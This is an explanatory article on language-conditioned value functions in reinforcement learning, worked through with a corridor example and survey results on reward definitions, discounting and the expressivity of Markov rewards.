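# Language-conditioned value functions in reinforcement learning

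## What is a language-conditioned value function?

A language-conditioned value function takes an agent's situation and an instruction in ordinary language, and returns a number indicating how well placed the agent is to carry out the instruction. For a robot arm with its gripper around a mug, the number should be high for "pick up the mug" and lower for "close the drawer". In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Normally an engineer has to write a new reward rule for each task, whereas almost anyone can write an instruction in ordinary language. *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey by Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) of robots that take instructions in words, describes writing reward rules as laborious and the results as rigid, since the robot cannot take on a new goal until somebody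 reprograms it.

Most recent work on language-conditioned value functions comes from robotics, but the underlying concepts are older and do not depend on robots. We can illustrate them with a simple corridor that has two doors.

### Reward, return and value

The corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a blue door at cell 0 and a red door at cell 4. An agent stands in one of the cells and can step left or right. If it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. For now, its only task is to reach the red door. It receives a reward of 1 when it arrives there and 0 for every other step. The episode (one attempt at the task) ends when it reaches the red door.

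The agent's state, s, is the cell it occupies. A state must include everything about the past that affects the future, a requirement called the Markov property. In the corridor, the cell number is enough. An action, a, is a step left or right. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, always stepping right is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every cell to choose the direction.

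The return is the sum of the rewards from the present moment t onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The corridor uses γ = 0.9, so a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its face value. A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows the policy π, and a Q-function gives the same expectation when the agent first takes a particular action:

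V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. For the best possible policy in the corridor it reads

V(s) = r(s) + γ max V(s′),

where the maximum runs over the available actions and s′ is the cell that each one leads to. (Where chance plays a part, an average over the possible next states takes the place of V(s′).) The equation lets one work backwards from the door. Cell 4 is worth 1, because the reward arrives there and the episode stops. Cell 3 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, cell 2 is worth 0.81, cell 1 is worth 0.729 and cell 0 is worth 0.656.

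These values are for the best policy. An agent that chooses each move by coin toss also reaches the red door eventually, but later, and its values for cells 0 to 4 are about 0.25, 0.30, 0.42, 0.64 and 1. A value therefore depends on both the state and the policy followed from it. It also reflects both delay and risk. A value of 0.81 can mean certain arrival in two steps, or a nine-in-ten chance of arrival in one step and no chance afterwards.

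The figures depend on when the reward is counted and whether the episode ends at the red door. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook (2018), assigns the reward to the step that earns it and gives the final state a value of 0. Under that convention, cell 3 would be worth 1 and cell 0 would be worth 0.729. If the agent could instead stay at the door and collect 1 at every step, cell 4 would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and every other cell would be worth ten times its present value. Neither change affects which way the agent should walk.

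### One function for many goals

Each task needs its own value function. The Horde architecture (2011) learned many value functions, one for each goal, from the same stream of experience. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced these with a single function V(s, g), which takes the goal g as a second input. In the simplest case, a goal is a state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering it and 0 otherwise. V(s, g) then approximates the discounted probability of reaching g from s.

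If any cell of the corridor can be the goal, the values fill a table of five rows and five columns, and the entry for state s and goal g is 0.9 raised to the number of steps between them. Anyone who has seen most of that table can guess the rest. Schaul and colleagues based a training method on this kind of regularity. They arranged known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and found a short list of numbers for every row and column such that multiplying the lists together approximately reproduced the table. They then trained one neural network to compute the lists for states and another to compute the lists for goals. Handling a new goal then takes only a pass through the second network.

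This worked well for goals that lay among the training goals. In the video game Ms. Pacman, where each pellet on the screen served as a goal, a function trained on 29 pellets produced value maps for five others that resembled maps learned directly for those pellets. It worked less well for goals in unfamiliar areas. When the training goals all lay in three rooms of a four-room maze, behaviour towards goals in the fourth room scored 24%, where random movement scores 0% and the best possible behaviour scores 100%.

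Schaul and colleagues specified goals as states or coordinates, and chose not to address where goals come from or how to represent them. A person giving a robot a goal seldom knows the goal's coordinates.

### From a goal to a sentence

Janner, Narasimhan and Barzilay (2017), in *Representation Learning for Grounded Spatial Reasoning*, took the next step and gave the function a written instruction in place of the coordinates. With l for the instruction, their equations are the ones above with one more input:

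Q(s, a, l) = r(s, l) + γ V(s′, l)

V(s, l) = max Q(s, a, l), over the actions a

A coordinate refers to the same cell on every map, but the cell described by "Reach the cell above the westernmost rock" depends on where the rocks are. A language-conditioned value function therefore has to identify the cell from the instruction and the current state before it can estimate how far away that cell is.

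Janner and colleagues tested this on ten-by-ten maps with grass, water and objects such as rocks, horses and hearts. They collected 3,308 instructions from paid volunteers for about 200 maps. Their network turned each instruction into a list of numbers and used part of the list as a filter that it slid across the map, which suits phrases like "two cells to the left of". Another part made values rise across the whole map in one direction, which suits "westernmost". On maps and instructions outside the training set, acting on the network's values scored 0.89, where 1 is optimal and 0 is random. A direct adaptation of Schaul and colleagues' design, with a text reader in place of the goal network, scored 0.61. Language was only part of the difficulty, because the original design still scored only about 0.5 on new maps in a separate comparison where it received the goal's exact coordinates. Janner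 and colleagues' network did worst on long instructions and on those that located an object through a chain of other objects.

Recent robotics work starts from the same definition. In *SeeQ*, Singh, Hu and colleagues (2026) define the state as camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The instruction l sets a reward r_l, which is 1 in states where the task is complete and 0 in all others. The standard Q-function gives the expected discounted sum of that reward after a short burst of movement. This sum is hard to learn for long tasks, so Singh and colleagues train their function to estimate the return for one subtask at a time. They use a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. The model first describes the current subtask in words, such as grasping an object before placing it, and then estimates the expected return for that subtask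 alone. *PF-RL* (2026) also uses a yes-or-no reward that depends on the state and the instruction, and allows for sensors that may not show the whole state. In other systems, the value function estimates something else, such as the time still needed or the share of the task already done.

### The corridor with two instructions

With a sentence as its second input, one function covers both doors.

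| | Cell 0 (blue door) | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (red door) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V for "go to the red door" | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Best action | right | right | right | right | episode over |
| V for "go to the blue door" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Best action | episode over | left | left | left | left |

To choose an action using V, the agent compares the values of the cells it could move to, so it must know where each action leads. A Q-function removes this requirement because it gives a value for each action directly. In cell 2, under "go to the red door", Q is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a step right and 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 for a step left. Under "go to the blue door", these values are swapped. V is 0.81 in cell 2 under both instructions, so its value in that cell alone doesn't show whether the function depends on the instruction.

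The agent's choice depends only on the order of the neighbouring values, and a function can get that order wrong while its numbers are nearly right. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a value function will steer the agent. Suppose that a learned function puts cell 3 at 0.80 and cell 1 at 0.82 under "go to the red door". Neither estimate is off by more than 0.1, yet the agent in cell 2 walks left to cell 1. Among the baselines that Janner and colleagues trained on correct values for local instructions, the one with a mean squared error of 3.23 produced better behaviour than one with an error of 1.30. In *Progress Predicts Policy*, Zhong and Lee (2026) found that a function for robots that matched the progress of human demonstrations did not reliably favour the movements that the demonstrators had made.

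### Policy, reward and value

A policy, a reward function or a value function can be conditioned on language. The three are easy to confuse because each takes a state and a sentence as input. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) distinguish tasks in which language is part of the problem, such as when an instruction states the goal, from tasks in which text is only an aid, such as a game manual. All three functions belong to the first group.

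A language-conditioned policy specifies what to do. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour et al., 2025) defines it as a mapping from a state and an instruction to probabilities over actions. A language-conditioned reward indicates whether the instruction has been fulfilled, and a language-conditioned value measures how promising the situation is. Under "go to the red door", the best policy gives "right" in both cell 0 and cell 3, and the reward is 0 in both. Only the value shows that the agent is closer to success in cell 3 (0.9) than in cell 0 (0.656).

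The textbook's *Introduction* calls rewards primary and values secondary, since a value is a prediction of reward. But decisions are based on values, because a reward that is 0 almost everywhere gives no guidance until the task is over. A policy that learns by imitation needs neither rewards nor values. Most current robot policies are trained this way, on recorded human movements, and their training doesn't assess whether a state is close to success.

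They still contain some of that information. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) took recordings of robots that succeeded or failed at a task and labelled each moment. The last moment of a success got 1, the one before it 0.99, the one before that 0.99 squared, and every moment of a failure got 0. This is the same pattern as in the corridor, with a discount factor closer to 1. They fitted a simple linear formula to the internal activity of a trained policy network. Given two moments from the same task and time step, the formula gave a higher score to the one with the higher label about 92% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the result "value-like" because the labels record how particular attempts turned out, not the expected return from a state.

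A policy and a value function are often used together. In Singh and colleagues' system, a policy trained by imitation proposes eight short movements, the Q-function scores each one for the current subtask, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-N steering, here with N = 8. It leaves the policy unchanged, and the Q-function can only choose among the movements the policy proposes.

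### The instruction as the source of the aim

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In reinforcement learning, people specify the aim through the reward. The textbook describes the reward signal as a way of communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and warns that an agent learns to maximise whatever reward it gets. Its example is a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might learn to capture them and lose the game.

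With a language-conditioned value function, an instruction replaces the hand-written reward. The system has to derive a rule such as "1 at cell 4, 0 elsewhere" from the words "go to the red door", and do the same for every other sentence a user might type. Luketina and colleagues point out that using instructions more widely therefore requires an automatic way to judge whether an instruction has been carried out. This is easy for a door at the end of a corridor but harder for "tidy up the table", one of the goals that Yao and colleagues hope to let people set in words.

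Two kinds of error can follow, and they need different remedies. The function may have the right reward but estimate future reward badly, as with the cells at 0.80 and 0.82 above. More experience of the same task with the same reward tends to correct that. Or the system may derive the wrong reward from the sentence. If it treats "red" as "blue", the function can accurately learn the second set of values in the table, and the agent will go to the wrong door. Further training on that reward makes it better at getting there. The values don't reveal this mistake because they correctly predict the reward that the system derived, so someone has to compare that reward with what the speaker meant.

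## How does an instruction define a value when no reward is given?

An instruction identifies an outcome, such as an open drawer. To define a value function, researchers must also decide how much to penalize delay, how to weigh a quick, risky attempt against a slow, safe one, and what to assume about the agent's future behavior. They make these choices differently and call most of the results "value", but they largely share a formal setting.

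### The instruction as part of the state

The corridor is an example of a Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. Such a process has states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving from one state to the next. *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a space of instructions and a probability distribution from which each episode's instruction l is drawn. The reward becomes r(s, a, l), and V(s, l) and Q(s, a, l) are still the expected discounted sums of that reward. *DAIL* also lets the transition probabilities depend on l, although in the corridor a step right leads to the next cell whatever the instruction.

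Their model builds on *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), in which each context picks out one ordinary decision process. These processes all share the same states and actions. The 2015 paper kept the rewards the same in every context and let the transitions vary. When the context is an instruction, the rewards usually vary and the transitions stay the same.

The extra input needs no new mathematics. As *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023) shows for contexts in general, one can treat the pair (s, l) as a single larger state. If the instruction stays fixed during an episode, the transitions of the larger process are

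P((s′, l′) | (s, l), a) = P(s′ | s, a, l) if l′ = l, and 0 otherwise.

Treating the instruction as part of the state leaves the optimal policy and its value unchanged. With two instructions, the five-cell corridor becomes a process with ten states, in two rows of five with no passage between them. The standard results about value functions then apply to V(s, l), provided the reward depends only on the current state, action and instruction. "Visit the blue door, then the red one" meets this condition only if the state records whether the agent has already visited the blue door.

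In this larger process the instructions are arbitrary labels, and nothing relates "go to the red door" to "walk to the red door". Xie and colleagues showed how this hurts learning in a small grid with ten possible goals. They replaced the sentences with numbers, assigned each number to a goal at random, and trained a standard algorithm on 1,024 recorded random walks, repeating this with between 1 and 512 numbers in use. The agent usually reached the right goal when there were fewer than 16 numbers, but its success fell sharply as the count grew, because each number then had fewer recordings. Doubling the size of the network did not solve the problem. Real sentences share words, which a network can exploit, but that help comes from the network and its training, not from the decision process.

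For a language model, the instruction is already part of the state. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) study language models that carry out tasks over many turns, such as browsing the web. The state is the task description followed by every action and observation so far, so the instruction is the first part of the input to the critic (a value function that evaluates a policy's actions). When a model writes a single answer, the state is the prompt plus the partial answer, an action adds the next word or fragment, and the value is the expected reward of the finished answer. For example, a critic that scores the prompt "write a limerick about taxes" together with two completed lines is a language-conditioned value function.

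### Three plans and several values

The formal setting does not specify which reward the instruction stands for. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists models that output a Q-value, a return, a normalised time to go, a stage with a progress score, or an expected future success. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for these models, also notes that their predictions differ in meaning.

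The differences matter as soon as an agent has to choose. Let T be the number of steps until the instruction is complete, with T infinite if that never happens. Suppose that the agent has three plans:

- Plan A always takes 10 steps.
- Plan B takes 1 step or 25 steps, with equal chance.
- Plan C takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise it fails for good at the fifth step.

| Quantity | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Order, best first |
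|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted success, γ = 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.486 | 0.531 | C, B, A |
| Discounted success, γ = 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.856 | A, B, C |
| Probability of success | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | A and B tie, then C |
| Expected time to completion | 10 | 13 | infinite | A, B, C |
| Expected time, with a failure costing 30 extra steps | 10 | 13 | 8 | C, A, B |
| Progress score at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | no order |

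All of these figures are correct for the same instruction and the same three plans.

### Discounted success

If completion gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the return is γ^T and the value is E[γ^T]. This value lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 for a goal the agent cannot reach. For plan B at γ = 0.9, it is (0.9 + 0.9²⁵)/2 = 0.486. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin et al., 2026) uses this quantity to choose goals for an exploring agent.

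The value V also gives a lower bound on the probability of finishing within n steps. An attempt that takes more than n steps contributes at most γⁿ⁺¹ to the average, so that probability is at least V − γⁿ⁺¹. For plan B and n = 24, the bound is 0.486 − 0.072 = 0.414, close to the true probability of 0.5. For plan A and n = 10, it is only 0.035, although plan A is certain to finish by then. A high value therefore indicates a good chance of success, but a low value may only mean that the task is long.

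*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) gives another interpretation of discounting, as equivalent to a known, constant risk at every step. With γ = 0.9, the agent behaves as though each step had a 10% chance of ending the attempt. Plan A has a 0.349 probability of getting through ten such steps. Plan B does better because half the time it finishes after one step.

This makes discounted success favour gambles on when the task finishes. Finishing at step 1 instead of step 10 gains 0.551, while finishing at step 25 instead of step 10 loses only 0.277. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020) studies the same effect with payments. Its theory implies that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must be risk-seeking about when a fixed prize arrives, but almost all subjects in its experiment, which used real incentives, violated this prediction. People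 may feel differently about a robot fetching coffee than about money, but the result is a reason to doubt that a person giving an instruction would share the agent's preference for plan B.

At γ = 0.99 the order of all three plans reverses, and A and B change places at a discount factor of about 0.96. An instruction like "open the drawer" does not determine γ. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), the discount factor encodes a preference for earlier rewards, models an unknown stopping time, and stabilises learning by reducing the error and variance that distant rewards bring. An engineer who sets γ to stabilise training therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the agent should take risks.

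E[γ^T] also depends on the behaviour that produces T, as with the coin-tossing agent in the corridor. *V-VLAPS* (2026) runs an existing robot policy and labels its successes and failures much as Zhang and colleagues labelled their recordings. The average of these labels is that policy's discounted success, mistakes included. Singh and colleagues make the choice of policy explicit by writing μ for the policy that takes over after the first short movement. Depending on the training method, μ is either the behaviour in the recordings or an improved policy that picks the best of several proposals.

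### Probability of success

Setting γ to 1 removes the preference for speed, so the value becomes the probability that the agent ever completes the instruction. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines this probability both for a given policy and for the best one. Only a probability of 0 under the best policy identifies a dead end, a state from which success is impossible, because a poor policy may fail every time from a state where a better one would succeed.

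This quantity alone is a poor guide. The best policy always reaches the red door eventually, so every cell of the corridor has a value of 1 and the agent has no reason to prefer right to left. The Bellman equation also no longer has a unique solution. In a locked room of two cells, with the door outside, the true probability of reaching the door is 0 from both cells. But without a discount, the equation only requires the two values to be equal, so 0.7 for both would satisfy it. Kolobov and colleagues need an additional procedure to remove such false solutions. With γ = 0.9, each value must be 0.9 times the other, so both must be 0.

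Some tasks nevertheless call for this measure. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of an expedition up Mount Everest, whose climbers may regard their own deaths as having infinite cost. They propose that the planner first maximise the probability of success, then choose the lowest-cost plan among those that reach that maximum. Under this rule, plan A ranks first, plan B second and plan C last.

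### Time to completion

The report uses "temporal distance" for the time still needed to complete an instruction. Its average, E[T], corresponds to an undiscounted reward of −1 for every step before completion. Unlike discounted success, this measure does not favor variable completion times, so plan A, which takes 10 steps, ranks above plan B, which averages 13.

The expected time to complete a task can't be used to compare plans that might fail. If there is any chance that the task never ends, the expected time is infinite, so a plan with a 1% risk of failure gets the same value as a plan with a 99% risk.

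The usual remedy is to penalize failure. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the last, and the last step gets 0 if the attempt succeeded or a large negative number, −C_fail, if it failed. The value function takes camera images and an instruction, and predicts the sum of these rewards.

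The penalty, C_fail, sets how many steps a failure counts as. Plan C's total is 5 steps plus one tenth of C_fail, so it beats plan A if C_fail is below 50 and plan B if C_fail is below 80. Amin and colleagues sensibly choose a constant large enough to give failed episodes low values, but the instruction doesn't specify it.

Kolobov and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty can also produce strange rankings. Suppose that a dead end has a penalty of 100. In another state, the only available action has a cost of 10.1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, and otherwise leads to the dead end. The expected cost of that state is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, so it ranks below the dead end even though the agent can still reach the goal from it. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up and take the penalty whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least as high.

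Amin and colleagues' function estimates the time needed under the behaviour in its training data, which is at first human demonstrations and later a mixture of those and the robot's own attempts. This time can be much longer than the best policy needs. From the middle cell of the corridor, the red door is 2 steps away for the best policy and 14 steps away on average for the coin-tosser. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal distance as the cost-to-go for an agent that minimises time, but takes its labels from the timestamps of recordings, so the labels match that description only where the recorded behaviour was as fast as possible.

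Temporal distance also has rival definitions. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Temporal Distances* that several natural ones coincide when each action has only one possible outcome. In that case the best discounted success is γ^T, and taking a logarithm recovers T. The definitions differ when outcomes are random. Myers and colleagues adopt a distance based on the logarithm of discounted reachability because it satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going through an intermediate point can never be shorter than the direct distance. That property helps an agent combine parts of separate recordings into a route that none of them contains. If the agent can stay at the goal once it arrives, this distance, expressed in steps at γ = 0.9, is 10 for plan A and about 6.9 for plan B, so plan B is nearer by this measure even though its expected time is longer.

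### Progress

A progress score runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end. The simplest version is the time elapsed divided by the total length of the recording. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) trains what it calls a value function on this ratio, taken from expert demonstrations and split into 50 steps of 2%.

The ratio depends on the past as well as the future, whereas a value depends only on the future. Suppose one demonstrator takes 2 seconds to grasp a mug and 8 seconds to put it on a shelf, while another takes 8 seconds to grasp it and 2 to put it away. At the moment of the grasp, the ratio is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, though the mug is in the same place and the same work remains. A network trained on both recordings would predict about 0.5. The ratio also doesn't reflect the length of the task, since it is 0.5 halfway through both a ten-second job and an hour-long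 one. For this reason, Huang and colleagues call normalised progress a coordinate within one trajectory rather than a cost to go.

Amin and colleagues normalise the remaining time by dividing it by the length of the task's longest episode. If that episode lasts 100 steps, a successful attempt lasting 20 steps starts with a value of −0.2. Dividing by each attempt's own length would start every successful attempt at −1, which would remove all information about speed.

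In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that their network's "value" is a task-relative progress signal and not the expected return of a policy, although the network has "value function" in its name. They divide the output into 201 bins from −1 to 0, as Amin and colleagues do, then add 1 to get a score between 0 and 1. The training targets are progress estimates from another model, which is given the whole recording, including the final image. They chose these estimates because elapsed time is an imperfect measure of task progress.

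The robot estimates how far it has got through the task, finds the part of a human demonstration at the same stage, and uses that part as an example for its next movement. This raised the success rate from 6.2% to 23.8% on tasks unlike those in training. Progress is a reasonable quantity here because the method uses the score to find the robot's current stage in the task, not to judge whether one action is better than another. The score also does not depend on an assumed future policy, because it places the present moment within a completed performance.

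Other researchers do the opposite and describe a value as progress. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) uses a network that predicts discounted success with γ = 0.99, which is a value in the standard sense, for "progress monitoring". Readers therefore have to check the training target to know what either term means.

### Values written in words

A value can also be a piece of text. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) starts from an instruction, such as "reaching the goal", and a human judgement, F, of how completely a description of the agent's behaviour fulfils it. The agent aims to maximise F. The paper's language value function takes a state and returns a written assessment of what the policy is likely to achieve from there. Like V^π, this assessment is specific to the policy being evaluated.

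They also rewrite the Bellman equation for text:

V(s) = G₁(G₂(d(a, r, s′), V(s′)))

Here d describes one step in words: the action, the reward and the next state. G₂ combines that description with the written assessment of the next state, so it corresponds to the plus sign in the ordinary Bellman equation. G₁ merges the results for different possible actions and next states, so it corresponds to the average. A language model carries out both operations. In a four-by-four grid, information about the goal spread outwards over repeated rounds, much as the values in the corridor spread back from the door. Feng and colleagues call the equations analogies and leave a rigorous theory to later work, so the guarantees of the ordinary Bellman equation do not carry over.

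A later paper with the same title, by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), tests the idea on mazes and board games. In the mazes, a language model assessed each move in writing by reading and combining several short random continuations. With eight continuations of three steps each, the average reward in one maze rose from −27.3 to −11.2. Written assessments without this look-ahead raised the reward to only −18.3 in that maze and lowered it in another, from −27.1 to −33.6. Most of the reliable benefit therefore came from the look-ahead, not from putting the value into words.

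The same researchers trained a small language model to assess positions in Breakthrough, a game in which players race pawns across a board. It identified the side with the advantage more than 85% of the time, compared with 61% for the best untrained model and 50% for guessing. The researchers determined the correct answers by playing positions out and counting wins, so they were grading the text against a probability of success, one of the numbers it was meant to improve on.

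For the three plans, a description such as "usually quick, but fails one time in ten" keeps information that 0.531 loses. The agent must still weigh speed against risk, but only when it chooses. Hong and colleagues train a critic to write summaries of likely futures. They assume that its critiques can be ranked from worst to best, for instance by how positive they sound, and prove under further assumptions that this ranking matches that of ordinary Q-values. Their method of combining summaries also discounts later events by giving more emphasis to the immediate future.

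A network can also keep the whole range of outcomes without using text. Amin and colleagues' network predicts a probability for each of its 201 bins before averaging them. One could use such a distribution over completion times to calculate expected time or discounted success at any γ, to the precision of the bins.

### The reward that remains

Most of the definitions above still use a reward. Discounted success and probability of success both give a reward of 1 on completion, and expected time gives −1 for each step before it. The language Bellman equation includes a reward in its description of each step. Myers and colleagues aimed to define a distance that requires no reward function, but their construction begins by assigning a reward to the goal state and 0 to every other state. Progress is the main exception, since a position within a recording is not a sum of future rewards, though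 one can still derive a reward from each increase in the agent's progress score.

"No reward" usually means that nobody has written a reward rule by hand for the particular task, but people still supply the missing information in other ways. Amin and colleagues have staff judge whether each attempt succeeded, while Huang and colleagues treat the end of a recorded segment, after some trimming, as the moment of completion. Designers choose the discount factor or the penalty for failure, and the training method determines whose future behaviour the value depends on. The instruction specifies the event that these judgements and choices refer to, though its wording may leave unclear what that event is.

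## Which instructions can a value over states represent?

A value function adds up rewards, and in the corridor each reward depends only on the cell the agent reaches. Rewards of this kind can express "Go to the red door." Other instructions concern what the agent did earlier, how its choices relate to each other, or what it could still do. For some of these, no reward based only on states works. Including a memory of the past in the state removes much of the difficulty.

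### Three definitions of a task

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the agent's latest step: the state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. They needed definitions of "task" that did not already mention reward, and used three:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy counting as unacceptable
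- an ordering of policies, for example from excellent to dangerous, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning particular sequences of states and actions of a fixed length

An ordering of trajectories can represent an instruction such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point within twenty".

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest possible value from the starting state. It expresses an ordering of policies if their values follow that order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do. Abel and colleagues proved that under each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

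### Two rooms and two buttons

One small task is enough to prove all three results. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms. Each room has a red and a green button, and the agent presses one on every visit. A policy fixes one button for each room. The instruction is "use a different button in each room", so only the policies red–green and green–red are acceptable.

Let x be the reward for the button that the policy presses in the first room, and y the reward for its button in the second. The same two rewards recur every two steps, so the value from the first room is

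V = (x + γy)/(1 − γ²).

The two acceptable policies together use each button in each room exactly once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs have the same total value whatever the rewards are. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher values than both unacceptable ones. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 each for red in the first room and green in the second, the acceptable policies rank first and last. Red–green has a value of 10 and green–red 0, while the unacceptable red–red and green–green have values of 5.26 and 4.74.

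The same example applies to orderings of policies, because a set of acceptable policies is a simple kind of ordering. It also applies to trajectories, because the returns over the first two steps, x + γy, add up in the same way. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the transitions does not help.

The other counterexample is less troubling. The agent starts in one state and never reaches a second, but the task accepts only one of the two actions available in that second state. Policies that differ only in that action produce exactly the same behaviour, so no reward can separate them, but few instructions would require this distinction.

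The theorem does not hold in every finite environment, although *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates it that way. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies. But the failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

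They also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so requiring one policy to be worth more than another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. A standard algorithm either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. The answer depends on the environment, however. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters because people expect the same instruction to work in more than one environment.

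### Always the same direction

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a test for whether a set of policies can be exactly the set of best policies under some Markov reward. It must be possible to list the allowed actions for each state so that a policy belongs to the set if and only if it always chooses from these lists. This is because the best policies all share one Q-function, so in each state, all actions with the highest Q-value are equally good, whatever the agent does elsewhere.

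"Always go in the same direction" fails this test. In the corridor, "always left" and "always right" are both acceptable, so the list for every cell must include both actions. A policy that goes right in cell 1 and left in cell 2 also chooses from these lists, so it must be among the best policies, even though it breaks the instruction.

"Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" fails for a different reason. The expected reward of the mixture is the average of the rewards for the three moves, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the mixture is one of the best policies, all three moves must have the same value, so "always play rock" is just as good.

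These results concern everything an instruction allows. Getting an agent to comply in one particular way is easier, because, as Skalse and Abate point out, any policy that makes a fixed choice in each state is best under some reward. If the instruction is to always go in the same direction, a reward for stepping right produces an agent that complies. But it gives a poor score to an agent that always goes left, which complies equally well. This is a serious flaw in a function used to judge proposed behaviour, as in best-of-N steering. Skalse and Abate add that learning rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so a reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

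### Adding memory to the state

The agent with the buttons could be rewarded correctly if the state recorded the last button it pressed. A reward of 1 for pressing the other colour would then give red–green and green–red the same high value, and give red–red and green–green nothing. If the state records the agent's first direction in the corridor, a reward for repeating it expresses "always go in the same direction".

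Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain when such memory is necessary. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. Four standard conditions on these preferences guarantee that a number, the utility, can represent them:

- Completeness: any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: the preferences do not run in a circle.
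- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: for any option ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

These conditions already yield a reward, the increase in utility at each step, but that increase may depend on the entire history. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their utility by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so the step can shrink the difference but not reverse it. They prove that preferences have a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions.

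The two-button example violates the fifth because the better button in the second room is the color the agent did not press in the first. In a 2022 follow-up that Bowling and colleagues cite, Abel and others showed that a richer state resolves this counterexample. The agent's state at the second choice then includes its first press.

Memory can also make an agent cautious. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble's average is 5.5. An agent can have this preference if it maximises the expected square root of its total reward, which is 2.24 for the certain reward and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, no Markov reward on the original states can apply a curve like the square root to the returns of all possible trajectories. If the state records the total so far, the reward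 for each step can be the increase in the total's square root.

### Red, then blue

For the instruction "Touch the red door, then the blue door", the value of a cell depends on whether the agent has already touched the red door. Suppose the episode in the corridor continues after the agent reaches the red door, and the agent receives a reward of 1 once it has touched both doors in order. An agent in cell 2 that has not yet touched the red door needs two steps to reach it and four more to reach the blue one, so its value is 0.9⁶ = 0.531. If it has already touched the red door, only two steps remain and its value is 0.9² = 0.81.

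| | Cell 0 (blue door) | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (red door) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V before touching red | 0.430 | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.590 | – |
| Best action | right | right | right | right | – |
| V after touching red | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Best action | episode over | left | left | left | left |

(The dash marks a combination that never occurs, because arriving in cell 4 counts as touching the red door.)

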